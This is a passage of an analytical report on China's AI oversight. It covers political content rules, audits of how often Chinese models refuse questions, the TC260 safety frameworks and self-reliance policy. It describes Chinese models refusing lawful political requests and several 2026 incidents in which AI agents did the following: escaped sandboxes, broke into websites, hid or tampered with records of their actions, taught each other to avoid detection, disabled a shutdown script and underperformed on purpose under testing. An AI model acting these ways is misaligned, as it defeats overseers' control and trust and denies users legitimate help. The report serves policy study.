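On the most lenient reading, a model could pass with 75 political failures in one test and 15 in the other. A real model would be unlikely to get both scores, since one that readily wrote subversive text in the first test would probably also answer questions it should refuse in the second. Only the third test penalises refusals. Refusing is also a safe strategy in the first test, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks and so counts as clean.

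Article 4 bans the content outright, with no 10% allowance, so the thresholds do not give companies permission to break the law. A regulator who found a single flagrant answer after release could still act on it. The arithmetic shows that a model can make many political mistakes and still pass the test as written, but the evidence suggests that the CAC is less forgiving.

### What the CAC enforces

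Article 21 of the measures relies on other laws for penalties, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. According to Pan and Xu, the CAC can fine or shut down companies that don't comply. They also quote a 2025 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, which found that specialised CAC teams had audited models with a "strong focus" on appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. If that is right, the regulator gives the few political risks on the list far more attention than their number would suggest. This finding is stronger evidence that the oversight protects Party rule than anything in the wording of the standard.

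From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". Pan and Xu cite the official account of its early results in Beijing. Baichuan, a model developer, stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. The firms 360 and DeepInsight Technology adjusted their software to block "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately.

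Chinese internet regulation typically groups political content with pornography, which makes its aims hard to separate because the same filter, team and inspection serve both. The Beijing account also describes regulators getting companies to repair their systems, with no mention of fines. Companies that expect a regulator to return have a reason to fix problems before they are punished, so a short list of penalties would be poor evidence of lax enforcement.

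Regulators were still running campaigns in 2026. The Ministry of State Security mentioned one of them, a joint campaign against abuses in AI applications, in its June notice on relay stations. The ministry also warns about foreign "ideological infiltration", but Chinese providers must filter political content no matter who is asking the questions.

### Rules that protect minors and consumers

Much of the same standard has little to do with the Party. If a chatbot is suitable for minors, parents must be able to limit the time their children spend on it, and providers may not sell minors services they lack the legal capacity to buy. Users must be able to stop a company from training on their conversations through an option no more than four clicks from the main screen. Companies need consent to train on personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. They must also provide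 a channel for complaints and set time limits for handling them.

The CAC's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft for public comment would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors, and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. It would also have barred emotional manipulation. These provisions address dependence and self-harm, which worry regulators in many countries. The draft repeated the ban on content that endangers national security, but that political duty does not explain why companion chatbots would get a separate set of rules.

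Protecting Party rule is a more useful explanation when it is limited to duties that a government without a monopoly on power would have little reason to impose. These include the bans on subversion and on harming the national image, but not the four-click rule. Some consumer rules may help the Party indirectly, since parents who see the state protecting their children from addictive software may think better of the state. But every popular policy, including food inspection, protects Party rule in that sense, and an explanation that covers all of them cannot be used to predict what regulators will do.

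### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

Researchers can learn what the rules require from companies' documents, and what users get by testing finished models. The US government has also run such tests, but academic audits are less open to the suspicion that one state is disparaging its rival's products.

In a study in *PNAS Nexus*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

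With Chinese prompts, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between zero and 2.8% of the time. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter, and DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, against 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models it was compared with. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. An answer like this may do more damage than a refusal because the user has no sign that anything is missing. The description of Liu could also be an error by a model with little information about him.

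These rates don't measure what an ordinary user experiences. Pan and Xu deliberately chose many subjects that the government censors. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, and they tested the models through programming interfaces, so they missed cases where a consumer app deletes a whole conversation.

A different test suggests that the restrictions rarely affect routine work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) asked eight models from Chinese providers questions about company reports. Of 23,736 attempts, 18 refusals remained, a rate of 0.08%. The main trigger was a Chinese political leader's name in the text the model had to read. Three versions of DeepSeek each refused five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a liquor company.

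Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed a sharper experiment with more recent models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and set them in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country by changing only the place names and the word for the government. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

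| Refusals of English requests | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The AI model Kimi offered a practical framework when a user asked for help organising a petition in a Canadian city. It declined the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels, although it was clearly able to help.

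In the same experiment, the Chinese models refused 32.6% of requests that only expressed a view and 59.7% of requests that would mobilise other people. They refused more than half of the mobilisation requests even when the aim was to support the government. Such crowds would be loyal, but the Party would not have organised them. Both results match a well-known finding about Chinese social media, where censors have often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. They also match Article 17, which makes "social mobilization" one of its two triggers for the filing procedure.

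The models also refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. This looks broader than the 2025 standard requires. The standard tells providers to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others, which should usually include lawful criticism. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be over-cautious because an answer that offends the regulator is riskier for them than an unnecessary refusal, though they cannot rule out other causes. Confusion about the requests is not a good explanation, because the three models that completed a separate check correctly recognised this kind of criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Some of the political control that users meet may therefore come from companies guessing what the CAC wants.

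This study also calls for caution. It is a preprint, and the American models also refused more often when the setting was China, so Chinese regulation cannot explain the whole effect. When the researchers compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, they found no statistically significant difference between Chinese and American developers (p = 0.243). The large gap appears when the same model is given the same request about different countries.

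The results also depend on the language of the request. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising stayed almost the same, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank by 42 percentage points. Part of the reason is that the models evaded 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, often by sending users to official channels. An audit that counts only open refusals will miss these evasions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about political figures, found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, and that some apparent refusals only meant that the model lacked information about the person.

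### Could training data explain the refusals?

A model may avoid a subject because a company trained it to, or because it learned from text on an already censored internet. If the censored text were enough to explain the avoidance, the audits would mainly be measuring the effects of decades of older censorship rather than of AI regulation.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this objection. In a large collection of Chinese training text, 1.64% of documents closely matched articles that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ran from about 3% to 24%. The researchers then gave Llama 2, an American open model, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original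 model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial American models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese, although no Chinese regulator had instructed their developers.

Messing, a co-author of the study, later found that newer models could complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates, so the influence has not faded. But these experiments measure how favourable a model's answers are, not whether it refuses to answer, and training on text that flatters the government does not obviously teach a model to refuse.

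Pan and Xu tested the objection in two ways. If the language of the training data were the main cause, the same model should behave very differently in Chinese and English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions about China, on which the public can find information even through a censored search engine. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on these questions, which would not be expected if the Chinese models were generally weaker or more likely to refuse questions.

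They offer a third piece of evidence more tentatively. The version of ChatGLM with the 10% refusal rate came out before the 2023 measures took effect, and the Chinese models released afterwards refused far more often. One early model is a very small sample, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it more willing to answer.

Other evidence points to filters that companies add after training. In the financial test, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the researchers used its maker's own service, but answered all of them when the researchers reached the same company through an intermediary. Training data cannot explain the difference, because the route a question takes does not change what a model has learned. The filter was also imprecise, since six of the 20 questions concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

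Restrictions can also be built into the model itself, as in DeepSeek's R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's political refusals persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained from it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have altered R1 to answer sensitive questions without retraining it from scratch, in one case by removing the parameters most associated with censorship, and that it still did about as well on general benchmarks. If a modest change is enough to make R1 answer, it had probably learned much of the information before later training taught it to withhold it.

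The objection also assumes that training data and regulation are separate causes, which is less and less true in China. The standard's 5% limit and its 96% and 98% pass marks apply to data before a model is trained on it, and a companion standard covers only training and fine-tuning data. During the 2025 campaign, Baichuan changed its data sources. A future Chinese model may refuse fewer questions because its training data left out the events they concern, and an audit that counted refusals would record this as an improvement.

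## How much of China's AI oversight addresses technological catastrophe?

Chinese officials have described catastrophic AI risks in more detail each year since 2024. But as of early October 2026, no binding rule appears to require developers to test for those risks before releasing a model. The most detailed official account is a framework from the standards committee TC260. It covers AI that escapes human control, helps people make weapons of mass destruction, or attacks computer networks. TC260 has issued three versions, all advisory. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which could turn some of this advice into law.

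### Xi's remarks of 25 April 2025

The Third Plenum ordered an AI safety supervision system in July 2024 but did not specify which dangers the system should guard against. In CSET's translation of the readout from the Politburo's study session on AI on 25 April 2025, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity, but he did not mention accidents, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

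Besides new laws and ethical rules, Xi asked for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. Monitoring and early warning could include testing what a new model can do, but he did not ask for such tests, and emergency response begins only after something has gone wrong.

One of the six paragraphs in Xinhua's summary of the speech is about risk. The others cover research and chips, industrial uses, government support for the sector, and international cooperation. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who gave the lecture that opened the session, may have said more about risk, but Xinhua did not report what he said.

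On its own, the brief readout is weak evidence that the leadership feared a catastrophe. But in September 2026, TC260 repeated the readout's sequence of monitoring, warning and response almost word for word, this time as a way to keep AI under human control.

### The framework of September 2024

TC260 had already identified the dangers that Xi left out of his speech. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), released on 9 September, lists 26 risks. Half come from the technology itself, such as biased training data and unreliable answers, and half from its uses. Three could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. An appendix matches each risk to the technical measures meant to address it.

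| Danger | TC260's description in 2024 | Technical measures paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans | Emergency controls for AI used in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety |
| Weapons | Non-experts find it much easier to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Limits on what a service can do, removal of features open to abuse, and tracing of end use |
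| Cyberattack | AI finds and exploits software flaws, cracks passwords, writes malicious code and sends phishing emails | Protection of the model from interference and tampering while it runs |

The measures only partly match the risks they are paired with. Protecting a model from tampering keeps its answers reliable, but it would not stop a customer from using an intact model to attack someone else. The measure for loss of control applies to systems in use in a ministry or a power grid, so it would not cover a model that escaped from its developer's test environment before deployment.

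The measures against weapons are better matched to the danger. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 tells developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data. Developers can do this before release, and it would reduce the weapons information a model can provide instead of relying on the model to refuse requests. TC260's list includes missiles but omits radiological weapons, which Western discussions usually group with the other three as CBRN.

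Loss of control comes last in the list, as one of the "ethical" risks, after a paragraph about changing attitudes to work and childbearing. The official English version says "there is a risk" of it, but the China Media Project's translation from the Chinese is more tentative, saying "it is not ruled out". In 2024 the drafters evidently considered it a remote possibility that they ought to mention.

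The most ambitious proposal, in the section on governance, is for China to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in certain industries. TC260 also wanted China to require safety protection for these systems from design through maintenance. A threshold based on capability could cover powerful models that only their developer's staff can use, which the existing filing procedure exempts. TC260 did not specify the threshold or say who would keep the register, and nothing suggests that regulators have created such a register.

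The framework also calls for a testing system based on levels of risk, a mechanism for sharing information about threats, and emergency plans and drills. Developers should test their models regularly, including in sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a program), and write up the results. Service providers should report incidents to the authorities. The framework sets no pass marks for any of this, whereas the standard for chatbots specifies how many keywords a company must collect for each political risk.

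### Version 2.0, September 2025

TC260 published the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre, which handles large network incidents, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards office in China, the new version kept the overall structure but added detail to every section.

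The treatment of loss of control changed the most. The new text describes AI that undergoes a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports. TC260 also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the document's governing principles, whereas the risk had previously appeared at the end of a long list.

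Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, was one of the experts who interpreted the change for the CAC's website. China Daily (2025) reported that he called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks in general to ensuring that technology remains under human control. He also listed the long-term survival of humanity among the things the framework protects, after national security and social stability. His enthusiasm is unsurprising, since such commentaries are meant to promote new policies and his institute researches frontier risks. Even so, the regulator chose to publish a text that treats human extinction as a legitimate subject for Chinese AI policy.

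*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as part of a "significant evolution" in the risks covered. The 2024 version had already described how AI could help non-experts build such weapons, so the 2025 drafters expanded an existing entry. They took more account of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. These models make the weapons problem harder because developers cannot trace how they are used after release.

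The measures also became more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. It counts more than 30 measures for the stages of a model's life, and mentions kill switches and shared risk databases. Some of this was already in the 2024 guidelines, such as the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, which Geopolitechs gives as an example.

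The second version also introduced a method for grading risks. This matters more than any single measure because regulators who want strict rules for a few dangerous systems and light rules for the rest first need a way to tell them apart. The method does not require companies to act on the results.

Sheehan and Singer also see an "unwavering focus" on information content in the 2025 text. Chinese experts have added catastrophe to a long list of concerns that still includes such content, and the framework alone does not show which of the two would take priority if both needed the same inspectors.

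### Why companies do not have to comply

The China Media Project called the first version of the framework "more a roadmap — or even a wishlist" than law. The CAC described the second as a "technical document" of the committee. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the third is "not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpted the interview.

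Wen's second point matters because Chinese companies have good reason to pay attention to advice from a committee the CAC oversees. TC260's documents can also lead to firmer requirements. According to a September 2026 commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, which shape rules for particular industries, which in turn shape what each company does.

When the government turned TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots into a national standard, it kept the tests for political content but dropped the clause on self-copying AI and weapons. The drafters may have thought that the clause didn't belong in a standard for chatbots, but nothing else yet requires companies to test for these catastrophic risks.

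### Associations, pledges and evaluations

A handful of institutions do the practical work on frontier risks in China, and none of them can compel a developer to cooperate.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its founders presented it around the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese contact but has no authority over companies. Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization to replace it in practice as the main channel for China's safety diplomacy. That would shift emphasis toward negotiations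 between governments, which cannot replace technical testing.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, have testers try to make their models misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support research on frontier AI safety. Western developers have made similar promises. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no fine.

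The most substantial work is a set of evaluations by Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework for managing frontier risks. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further until the danger has been dealt with.

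The laboratory then tested recent models from several countries in seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The results were mixed:

- No model crossed a red line in any area.
- No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or for uncontrolled AI research.
- Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication.
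- Most models crossed it for persuasion and manipulation.
- For biological and chemical risks, the testers could not rule out that most models had crossed it.

The last result is the most worrying because it means the testers did not know. Finding out would require a detailed study of how an attacker might use a model, which is slower and more sensitive than running a set of questions. The reassuring result on cyberattack now looks less reliable. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

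Chinese institutions acknowledge weaknesses in their own safety testing. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, described defences as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly difficult. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre of the CAC, discussed gaps in current compliance work with state television. He said China still lacked routine professional testing for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails (reported in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Guardrails are meant to stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen. If nobody tests them routinely, regulators have little basis for judging whether any Chinese model is safe in this respect.

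The government has also added AI safety to its national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, which mentions it alongside more familiar risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan assigns work to government departments but does not specify what developers should check before releasing a model.

### The break-ins of 2026

According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI assigned about 1,200 agents to a benchmark of real software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways out of their sandboxes. They left each other notes, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. None alerted a human. Independent investigators found that at least a fifth had shown interest in tampering with records of their actions.

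In its first public warning, on 5 August, the security ministry advised consumers on permissions and passwords. Over the next six weeks, official comment became more frequent and more technical. On 29 August a science ministry newspaper published a long, sober account of the attack, stressing that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and asking how developers could detect such behaviour in time. ChinaTalk noted that the account proposed no policy.

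On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, held a press conference on AI security. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she said recent incidents at several technology giants showed the risk of advanced models losing control. Some models had bypassed sandboxes during safety tests and gained access to real systems outside them. She also said that AI was making it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics, but described the danger as violations of research ethics and did not mention weapons.

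TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to warnings from researchers at American AI companies. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him calling for all countries "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Two days later, the security ministry returned to the subject, citing a case from May and June in which OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' website.

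Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* summarises the ministry's article. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages, shared answers to test tasks and taught each other how to avoid detection. When administrators deleted pages, some agents issued warnings while others prepared backups. The ministry concluded that one agent's misbehaviour may be manageable, but a trick one agent discovers can spread to all of them. It also blamed the companies involved for not warning the public promptly, and said similar activity had then reappeared on another platform.

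The ministry usually writes about spies and leaks, but this article describes machines that cooperate against their operators' wishes, with no foreign intelligence service behind them. Still, the only developers these warnings name are American. State-run social media accounts pushed the message that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for help. ChinaTalk found that the Chinese model was mostly useful for working out afterwards what had happened.

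Officials also had a diplomatic reason to present China as the responsible power, since Xi was due to meet Donald Trump at the end of September with AI on the agenda. That might explain the volume of the warnings, but the incidents were real, and officials would not have needed to include technical detail if they had only wanted to embarrass the United States.

### What version 3.0 added

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control partly as something that has already begun. Under model safety, it describes systems that obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed note gives examples: one model disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, another deliberately performed worse when it noticed it was being tested, and others broke out of isolation and into real external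 systems to raise their test scores. Two years earlier, the same committee had listed loss of control under ethics, as a concern for the future.

TC260 now gives cyberattack its own heading and distinguishes people who use AI to attack from AI agents that form the intention to attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It says such agents could cause large network incidents without warning. Only screening users for bad intentions would miss this danger, because the user might have asked for something harmless.

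The preface says that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help build better models, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The general principles refer to "catastrophic risks" from AI and call for research into norms that countries could agree on. TC260 also promises timely measures against risks to "human survival and development".

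However, the text calls only for "research" on the norms, so they do not exist yet. The same paragraph of principles makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. TC260 regards preventing harm as the framework's starting point and purpose, and evidently sees no contradiction between that and putting innovation first.

The new version's most practical contribution is its advice on agents. According to the OhmyNews commentary, an appendix recommends that operators give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, require human approval for high-risk actions, and withdraw the agent's credentials when they retire it. The commentator compares this to how a company manages its staff. Chinese cybersecurity experts had recommended similar controls after the Hugging Face attack. These controls would limit an agent that misbehaves within an organisation, but would do less to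 limit a model that someone downloads and runs without them.

### What is binding in October 2026

Neither the compulsory assessment for public chatbots nor the AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law requires a test for catastrophic risk. On the public evidence, a Chinese company can therefore release a new model without anyone checking whether it could help make a biological weapon, break into a power company or escape from its sandbox.

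The rules for agents come closest to filling this gap. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by an agent, and to recover from it. Users should know which decisions an agent has made on its own and keep the final say. These duties concern how an agent operates. A requirement to "improve" an ability is also hard to enforce, because a company can claim that any small improvement complies.

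The mandatory national standard for agent safety could be a much stronger safeguard, because companies would have to follow it. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. It was still being drafted in September 2026. How well it protects against catastrophe will depend on details such as whether agents have to pass a containment test before release. It will also depend on whether the standard covers models that a company uses only internally, since the Hugging Face attack began in that kind of use.

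Broader legislation is further away. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into such legislation, according to The Straits Times.

There also appears to be no public case of a Chinese regulator or developer holding back a model because of a catastrophic risk. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the CAC often gets companies to fix problems quietly and a delay during the filing process might never become public. But the filing process doesn't test for catastrophic risks, so a regulator would have had to raise the issue outside that process.

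### Is the concern real?

The best evidence that the concern is real is how the texts have changed. TC260 has revised its account of loss of control each year in response to technical developments. A government copying Western language for diplomatic effect would have little reason to make these revisions in a technical document for domestic companies. CAC officials now discuss sandbox escapes and deceptive models in public with some precision. Senior politicians have also taken up the subject. Xi's call in July 2026 for lasting human control of AI was much more specific than the phrase "unprecedented risks" used in April 2025.

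Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". Reuters found that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable. This may explain why official texts contain many standards and assessments but little about stopping AI.

The case against is that concern about catastrophe has so far placed very few demands on anyone. Officials have enforced content rules since 2023 and made companies change their data and filters, but in the two years since the first framework they have not imposed a comparable duty covering weapons knowledge or loss of control. ChinaTalk concluded after the Hugging Face attack that Beijing understood the threat would eventually reach China but did not yet see it as urgent. It cited Kyle Chan, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, who compares AI safety to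 climate policy a decade ago and expects serious action only when the leadership sees a domestic problem.

China's support for open models suggests that preventing catastrophe is not yet a leading aim of its AI oversight. TC260 acknowledges in the 2026 framework that users can remove or weaken an open-source model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot repair every copy after release. The only reliable time to check such a model for dangerous abilities is therefore before publication, and a test at that stage would be among the first measures to expect if preventing catastrophe were a leading aim. China's leading developers nevertheless publish many of their strongest models, state media celebrate them for it, and ChinaTalk expects no major change of course without a sudden incident. Open models do have real safety benefits, because outsiders can inspect them and use them for defence.

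The two cases are compatible. The experts and regulators who write about catastrophic risk seem sincere, and they have persuaded the leadership to adopt some of their language, but they have not yet obtained a rule that would stop an AI release. Institutions often adopt general language before specific rules. Chinese regulators, for example, wrote their detailed content tests only after the general rules for generative AI were in place. With the mandatory standard for agents, regulators will have to decide for the first time what a dangerous system must be unable to do.

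## How far does the security framing serve technological self-reliance?

Chinese authorities have used national security powers over AI most forcefully to stop technology and skilled people from leaving the country, especially for the United States. In April 2026 they ordered Meta to give up an AI company it had bought. By May they were reportedly making leading engineers at private firms get permission to travel abroad. No authority has publicly used comparable powers against a Chinese model that might cause a catastrophe. There is less evidence that the security framing reduces China's dependence on foreign suppliers. The best-documented step against foreign chips was a summons to Nvidia, which carried no penalty.

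### Zeng's argument about mobilisation

The argument that Chinese leaders use security language to promote AI predates these measures. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng, a professor at Lancaster University, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng draws on the Copenhagen School's theory of securitisation, in which a leader's claim of a threat justifies extraordinary steps only if the audience accepts it. Governments often make such claims to restrict people, but in Zeng's account the Chinese government makes them to get people to work harder on AI.

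The security framing would suit the way China builds its AI industry. Central leaders set broad goals, and provinces and cities write their own plans with local companies and universities. A mayor who hears that AI is vital to national security has a political reason to fund it as well as a commercial one.

According to Zeng, three conditions encourage the security language: old anxieties about China's technology, the regime's need for security, and rivalry between great powers. The old anxieties are still visible in the white paper, whose preface begins its account of modern China with the Opium War of 1840. The preface doesn't mention technology at that point, but Chinese schools teach the war as a lesson in what happens to a backward country.

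Zeng's evidence is the official discourse on AI, which can show that leaders linked AI to national weakness and foreign rivalry, as Xi did at the Politburo's 2018 study session, but not that anybody acted because of the language. The State Council's 2017 AI plan told local governments to "forcefully develop new AI industries" and to build industrial parks, which most of them would have wanted anyway for growth and tax revenue. The Carnegie Endowment calls the boom of those years, with its heavy investment and minimal regulation, the "Go-Go Era". It attributes China's approach partly to the earlier success of state-led development in 5G, where Huawei and ZTE had advanced quickly. On that account, officials were repeating an industrial policy that had worked, and the security language may have added little.

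Separating the two explanations would take a different kind of study, such as one that checks whether local spending on AI rose after the leadership's language changed, or one that compares AI with an industry that Beijing promoted without calling it a security matter.

Zeng's later work also gives reason to doubt that self-reliance is the whole explanation. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that the American chatbot's success raised fears in China about falling behind in technology and about ideological and regime security. Zeng connects the resulting rules on generative AI to domestic stability. ChatGPT could therefore lead officials both to support Chinese developers and to restrict what their models may generate.

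Zeng ended his 2021 article by warning that security language could turn Chinese policy inward and make it techno-nationalist, which might seriously damage the AI industry it was supposed to help. The measures of 2026 have made that warning more relevant.

### What the English white paper softens

The white paper openly promotes self-reliance in both languages, but the Chinese text is franker about why China needs it.

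| Section | Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.3 | 一些关键核心技术仍受制于人 | Others still control some key core technologies | Omitted |
| III.3 | 加快攻克重要领域“卡脖子”技术 | Speed up breakthroughs in "chokehold" technologies in important fields | "accelerate breakthroughs in critical technologies" |
| IV.1 | 不发展是最大的不安全 | Not developing is the greatest insecurity | "stagnation leads to insecurity" |

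The clause missing from section I.3 opens a list of risks in key sectors. The translators also removed the next clause, which says that the economic recovery does not yet have a firm basis. They kept the rest of the list, including disasters, workplace accidents, serious crime and dangers to Chinese people overseas, so they were evidently willing to admit to problems in general. They removed the two problems that a foreign government could exploit in a trade dispute. The white paper came out during such a dispute and condemns recent American tariffs at length.

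The English version omits the clause on China's dependence on foreign technology but keeps the passage on its ambition for self-reliance in chips and AI. Xi had already admitted much the same dependence in his published explanation of the Third Plenum resolution. The omission matters mainly because the clause lists foreign control of technology as a threat to national security, which readers of the English version would not know.

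The change in section IV.1 affects the argument more. "Stagnation leads to insecurity" is a truism, while calling a lack of development the *greatest* insecurity ranks it above other dangers. Under the second wording, an official who wanted to delay a risky AI system would have to answer the objection that delay is itself the greatest security risk.

Still, the sentence is about the economy as a whole. The translators may have taken "stagnation" from a warning two sentences later against a standstill in development, reform and opening up. The next item in the list makes security the precondition for development, and the chapter's introduction calls development the "primary task" and national security the "top priority". The text uses so many superlatives that no single one determines what officials should do about AI.

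Section IV.2 connects the doctrine more directly to technology controls. It calls China's right to development one of the "red lines" of national security, opposes the abuse of export controls, and says China will respond strongly to anyone who undermines that right. It also lists "technology wars" among the serious threats to China. American limits on chip sales thus count as a security threat under the doctrine, and officials can treat responding to them as security work.

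### Nvidia and foreign chips

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and switch them off remotely. It told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks and hand over supporting material.

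The worry had some basis in American politics. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that some members of Congress wanted tracking functions in exported advanced chips. This proposal does not show that the H20 had such a function, and Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is typically not an administrative penalty under Chinese law. The CAC does not appear to have published any finding on the chip since.

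The CAC cited the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and a regulator worried only about spying could have asked the same questions. But the summons also showed Chinese companies that buying American chips carried a political risk, which helps Chinese chipmakers whether or not the CAC intended it. A published technical test would help show whether security or self-reliance mattered more to the CAC.

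Officials have reportedly also pressed state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. No published order appears to require this, so it is hard to establish how widely it applies or whether anyone enforces it. Chinese makers held 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, from May 2026. China had therefore made substantial progress towards supplying itself but still bought more than half of these chips from foreign companies. It is unclear how much of the Chinese share is due to security pressure, because American export bans, price and better Chinese products would also have raised it.

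### Meta's purchase of Manus

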